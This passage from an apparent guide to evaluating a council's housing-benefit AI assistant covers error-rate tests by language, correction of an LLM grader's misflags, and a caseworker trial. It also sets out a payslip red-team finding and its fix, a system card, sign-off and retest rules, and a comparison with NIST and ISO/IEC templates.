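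The English set has the original 300 cases and 70 more. The markers find 7 errors in the 370 English answers (1.9%), none of them serious, and 20 in the 370 Polish ones (5.4%), two of them serious. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the council keeps Polish switched off until the supplier improves it.

It does not have the resources to test 370 cases for every group. For self-employed claimants and people who struggle to write, it adds questions to the hard set, where any serious error blocks the launch. These questions could reveal a dangerous failure but not a modest difference in error rates, and the profile should state that limit.

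### Correcting an automated grader

After launch, the assistant handles about 2,500 enquiries a month, too many for staff to mark, so the council uses a second language model as a grader. The council has decided that an error rate above 4% in any month requires action. In the first month, the grader flags 6% of answers as wrong.

That looks like a breach, but the grader makes mistakes too. Suppose it catches 90% of real errors (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of good answers (its specificity). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two sources of flags, which are real errors that the grader catches and good answers that it flags by mistake:

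share flagged = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate).

Solving for the true error rate gives

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 3.4%.

Of 10,000 answers, about 345 would be wrong, and the grader would flag 310 of them. It would also flag about 290 of the 9,655 good answers, so almost half of its flags would be false alarms even though it passes 97% of good answers.

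The formula assumes that the council knows both of the grader's rates and that they stay the same in live use. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends estimating the rates from answers that people have already marked, and reporting a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If the council got the 97% from a test in which the grader wrongly flagged 6 of 200 good answers, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 6.4%. At 1.1%, the assistant's error rate would be about 5.5%, but at 6% or more, every flag could be a false alarm. The council can't tell from this whether the assistant has breached the 4% limit, so staff mark a random 300 of the month's answers themselves.

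The assumed rates are realistic for a good grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. The paper had to assume that these rates also held for pairs of comments by two human reviewers, which it had not tested.

Other graders do much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported no errors in one batch. The paper warns that a reported error rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some answers independently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when a grader is weak, because the formula's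 denominator approaches zero.

Measuring sensitivity is the hardest part for the council, because it requires wrong answers and the assistant produces few. At an error rate of 3%, staff would have to mark over 3,000 answers to find 100 errors. They could use errors from earlier builds, but these may be easier to spot than the ones that remain.

### The test with caseworkers

The caseworkers are supposed to correct any mistakes in the pre-filled forms, and the council needs evidence that they do. NIST's generative AI profile, a voluntary list of actions for managing the risks of AI that produces content, suggests involving end users and operators in testing, and testing people's proficiency separately from the AI's abilities.

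Each of the 20 caseworkers decides 20 fictional claims. The assistant filled in ten of the forms, and people filled in the other ten by hand. Each set of ten contains two planted errors, such as a rent figure that doesn't match the tenancy agreement. The council swaps the sets between caseworkers so that neither kind of form gets the easier claims.

The caseworkers catch 34 of the 40 errors in the handwritten forms and 33 of the 40 in the pre-filled ones, and they finish the pre-filled claims faster. But with only 40 errors in each set, the council can't rule out that pre-filling raises the share of errors caseworkers miss by about 16 percentage points.

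### One red-team scenario, from plan to retest

The council's red team had already tested build 2.2, and one of the test scenarios concerned pay periods. A claimant who earns £1,200 every four weeks gets 13 payments a year, which comes to £1,300 a month. If the assistant enters £1,200 as monthly income, the form understates the claimant's income by £100 a month. Under a scheme that reduces benefit by 65p for each extra pound of income, the claimant gets £65 a month too much and owes the council £780 after a year.

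| Field | Entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Build 2.2, on a copy that cannot reach real claims | Testers can't harm a claimant |
| Testers | Two caseworkers, a welfare adviser and a payroll clerk, none of whom built the assistant | They know what real payslips look like |
| Instructions | Upload payslips as a hurried claimant would, and mention the pay period only if the assistant asks | Readers can judge how hard the testers pushed |
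| Definition of failure | A wrong monthly income reaches the form without a warning | Testers agree on it before they see results |
| Attempts | 20 four-weekly payslips, 10 weekly and 10 monthly | A count of failures means little without the number of attempts |
| Result | The assistant got 9 of the 20 four-weekly payslips wrong, and the others right | It shows where the problem lies |
| Severity | Serious, because it puts people in debt | It decides whether the launch can go ahead |
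| Cause | The form had one income box, and the instructions told the model to copy the net pay into it | A fix should address the cause |
| Fix | The model copies the amount and the pay period into separate boxes, and ordinary code does the conversion. If the period is missing, the assistant asks for it | Someone can check exactly what changed |
| Retest | On build 2.3, the original 40 payslips and 60 new four-weekly ones produced no wrong incomes | New payslips show that the fix works beyond the original examples |
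| Side effects | The assistant asked an unnecessary question about 3 of the 10 monthly payslips | A fix can make ordinary cases worse |
| Closure | The benefits manager closed the finding and added the scenario to the hard cases | Later versions could bring the error back |

The person who wrote the 60 new payslips had not seen the fix. The council accepted the unnecessary questions because answering one takes a few seconds, whereas repaying £780 could take a claimant years. It also moved the conversion from the model to ordinary code, which multiplies by 13 and divides by 12 the same way every time.

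### A one-page card for the whole system

Staff and advisers can use the system card to see what the council is using. Its last column shows what the council has tested and what it has only been able to ask about.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | Housing-benefit assistant, build 2.3, with a model from the vendor and a filter and search software from the reseller | Suppliers' statements, and the council checked the version numbers |
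| Use | Answers questions and pre-fills forms in English | Council's decision |
| Do not use for | Deciding claims, other benefits, or people who may lose their home this week | Council's decision |
| Training data | Public and licensed text up to June 2026 | Vendor's statement, untested |
| Personal data | The vendor deletes uploads after 24 hours and does not train on them | Vendor's promise in the contract, untested |
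| General ability | 91% on a public benchmark | Vendor's test of the model alone |
| English results | 7 of 370 cases wrong, none seriously | Council's test |
| Polish results | 20 of 370 cases wrong, two seriously, so Polish is off | Council's test |
| Filter | Blocks other people's personal details, but also blocked 4 of the 370 English enquiries by mistake | Reseller's description and council's test |
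| Known weaknesses | Misreads some handwritten tenancy agreements and asks unnecessary questions about pay | Council's test |
| Human check | A caseworker decides every claim and can see which boxes the assistant filled in | Council's procedure |
| Help | A telephone number and the ordinary form | Council checked both |

A caseworker can tell from the first three items whether the card applies to the task at hand. The data entries show a privacy officer which promises to investigate, and the results and weaknesses show an adviser what to double-check. The last two items are for a claimant who gets a wrong answer.

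The council documents the whole system. NIST's draft documentation standard, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers only models and datasets, on the grounds that documentation of whole systems is less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology had urged NIST to give clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST has a reasonable case for waiting to standardise system documents, but the council can't wait, because claimants will use the whole system.

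### The signature page

A real page would name each person as well as giving their role.

| Field | Entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve build 2.3 in English, for questions and pre-filled forms | The approval covers one version and one use |
| Evidence owner | The head of testing confirms that the file includes every result, good or bad | Someone must answer for missing evidence |
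| Independent reviewer | A statistician from another council, who would delay the launch | The project team has an interest in a favourable review |
| Recorded dissent | "The test with caseworkers is too small to show that they will catch errors in pre-filled forms." | The official cannot later claim that nobody gave a warning |
| Response | A second caseworker checks the income on every pre-filled form while the council runs a larger test | It shows what the official did about the warning |
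| Remaining risk | In 30,000 enquiries a year, up to about 1,200 errors, including up to 300 serious ones | "Below 1%" sounds smaller than 300 people |
| Official accepting the risk | The director of benefits, who can refuse and who answers complaints | One person is responsible for the decision |
| Expiry | 31 March 2028 | Benefit rates change each April |
| Changes that force a retest | See the next table | The approval should not cover a different system |

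The director overrules the reviewer because callers wait 40 minutes and some give up. That is a legitimate reason, and writing it down lets an auditor check the waiting times later. The reviewer's objection stays in the document in the reviewer's own words, even though the director has responded to it.

For the larger test, the council needs about 160 planted errors in each kind of form. If pre-filling makes no difference, this gives the council an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point drop in the share of errors that caseworkers catch. After telling caseworkers, the council adds fictional claims to the ordinary queue over six months. This costs less than taking 80 people off their work for a day, and caseworkers will probably treat the claims more like real ones.

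### Expiry and retesting

An expiry date forces the council to review the evidence again even if nobody has noticed a change. The assistant goes offline on 1 April 2028 unless the director has signed a new page. If the approval continued until someone objected, a busy office could rely on old evidence for years.

Some changes call for reassessment before then. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, advises organisations to consider reassessment when the intended use, users, data, performance, surroundings or legal requirements change, and to complete any reassessment before making the change. TAIRC's list of material changes also includes new system instructions, filters and subcontractors.

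| Change | What the council does before the change goes live |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Repeats every test on fresh cases and checks the grader again |
| New instructions, filter or search settings | Reruns the hard cases and old red-team failures, then marks 300 fresh cases if any answer gets worse |
| New benefit rates or law | Updates the guidance and correct answers, then tests every affected topic |
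| New language or group of users | Runs the language or group comparison and updates the impact assessment |
| New power, such as submitting forms | Prepares a new set of documents and a new signature page |
| New reseller or subcontractor | Confirms the configuration and data terms, then reruns the hard cases |
| Security patch or new page layout | Records the change and runs 50 routine questions |

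The council has to check the grader again because the grader may judge a new model's answers differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that reusing a grader's measured rates for another model assumes those rates stay the same.

These rules work only if the council finds out about changes. Its contract requires the reseller to give 30 days' notice, but the vendor might replace the model without telling the reseller. The council therefore sends the assistant the same 50 questions every night. Language models vary their wording, so the council compares the facts in the answers and investigates if several change at once.

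### Checking the fields against NIST and ISO/IEC

The council compares its fields with three published templates to find anything it has missed. The NIST draft column uses that standard's more detailed default profile for models. The last column follows the headings and advice in ISO/IEC 42005.

| Council's field | NIST generative AI profile | NIST draft documentation standard | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
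| Purpose | Suggested | Recommended | Intended and unintended uses |
| Exact version | Suggested for the inventory | Identification required, for the model only | System information |
| Human baseline | No specific action | No field | No separate heading |
| Pass marks | Suggested for "go/no-go" decisions | No field | Thresholds for sensitive uses, not test scores |
| Results by group | Suggested, including subgroups | Optional | Fairness and discrimination |
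| Test with caseworkers | Suggested | No field | No separate heading |
| Grader's errors | Suggested | Optional, as uncertainty estimates | No separate heading |
| Red-teaming | Suggested, with the testers' instructions | Optional | Failures and foreseeable misuse |
| Independent review | Suggested | Optional, as third-party evaluation | No separate heading |
| Signed risk acceptance | Results go to approvers, but no signature | No field | Approval process |
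| Retest triggers | Suggested for new domains and altered models | Versioning policy recommended | Reassessment after changes |
| Expiry of approval | Periodic review | No field | Frequency of assessment |

None of the three has a specific place for the human baseline, although the council needed one to choose a sensible limit for all errors. NIST's generative AI profile comes closest to the evaluation profile and suggests modelling measurement errors. It also warns that tests before deployment may not match the conditions of real use, which is why the council marks live answers after launch.

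The draft documentation standard's basic template for models requires only the information that identifies the model. Evaluation is optional, so a supplier could conform to the template without publishing any test results. But Amironesei and Dunietz let anyone write a stricter profile that makes optional fields compulsory. A group of councils could write one for benefits software that requires evaluation results and known limitations, then ask for it in their contracts. The draft may still change. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards, reports that comments closed on 16 September and that NIST plans to pass the final draft to a standards body.

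ISO/IEC 42005 is mainly useful for the council's impact assessment. Standards Australia (2025) lists the standard's headings for benefits and harms, including two the council had not covered, explainability and environmental impact. For explainability, the council changes the form so that each pre-filled box names its figure's source document, which also helps caseworkers check the figure. Because the standard also has a heading for people other than direct users, the council considers how a wrong form can delay a landlord's rent.

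### The objection of cost

A small office might reasonably object that it can't do all this. Marking 1,040 answers twice, at four minutes each, takes about 140 hours. The human baseline takes another 40 hours, the first test with caseworkers takes 140, and the red-teaming takes perhaps 100. That is 420 hours, or 12 weeks' work for one person. At £30 an hour it costs about £12,600, before anyone writes the documents or runs the larger test.

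The cost of testing this assistant is easy to justify. If the payslip error left 17 claimants with a £780 debt each, they would together owe more than that cost. Several councils could also share the hard cases and the Polish questions, as long as each tests its own configuration. TAIRC suggests that small agencies collaborate this way, narrow the use, or require the vendor to support the testing.

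But the same work would be excessive for a tool that helps staff find the right page of published guidance. ISO/IEC 42005 allows a briefer assessment to decide whether a system needs the full one. The council asks four questions:

- Could a wrong output affect someone's money, rights or safety before anyone checks it?
- Does the tool handle personal data?
- Can it send, change or delete anything?
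- Will people rely on its output without reading the source?

One "yes" means the full set. The search tool gets four answers of "no", so a single page is enough.

| Field | Entry for the search tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Finds pages for staff, who read the page itself and never enter claimants' details |
| Risk level | Low, and the data protection officer agrees |
| Version | Search build 1.2, with guidance of 1 March |
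| Test and baseline | Found the right page for 57 of 60 recent staff searches, against 51 for the old search |
| Pass mark | At least 54 of 60, which the council set before testing |
| Attempts to break it | Two people spent two hours on it and found that it sometimes ranks last year's rates first |
| Fix | The tool now hides expired pages, and the same searches no longer return them |
| People responsible | The guidance editor owns the evidence, and the office manager approves the use |
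| Expiry | One year, or sooner if the tool starts writing answers or claimants get access |

This takes about two days. With three misses in 60 searches, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%, which would be unacceptable for advice to claimants. Here, staff who get the wrong page can usually see that it is wrong and search again.

The shorter set still has a baseline, a test, an attempt to break the tool and a named person who approves it. TAIRC warns against using proportionality to justify leaving out a whole class of evidence. A low-risk label saves a project team 12 weeks of work, so the data protection officer checks the four answers before the team starts. After three months, the officer also checks the search logs to see whether staff have begun to paste in claimants' details.
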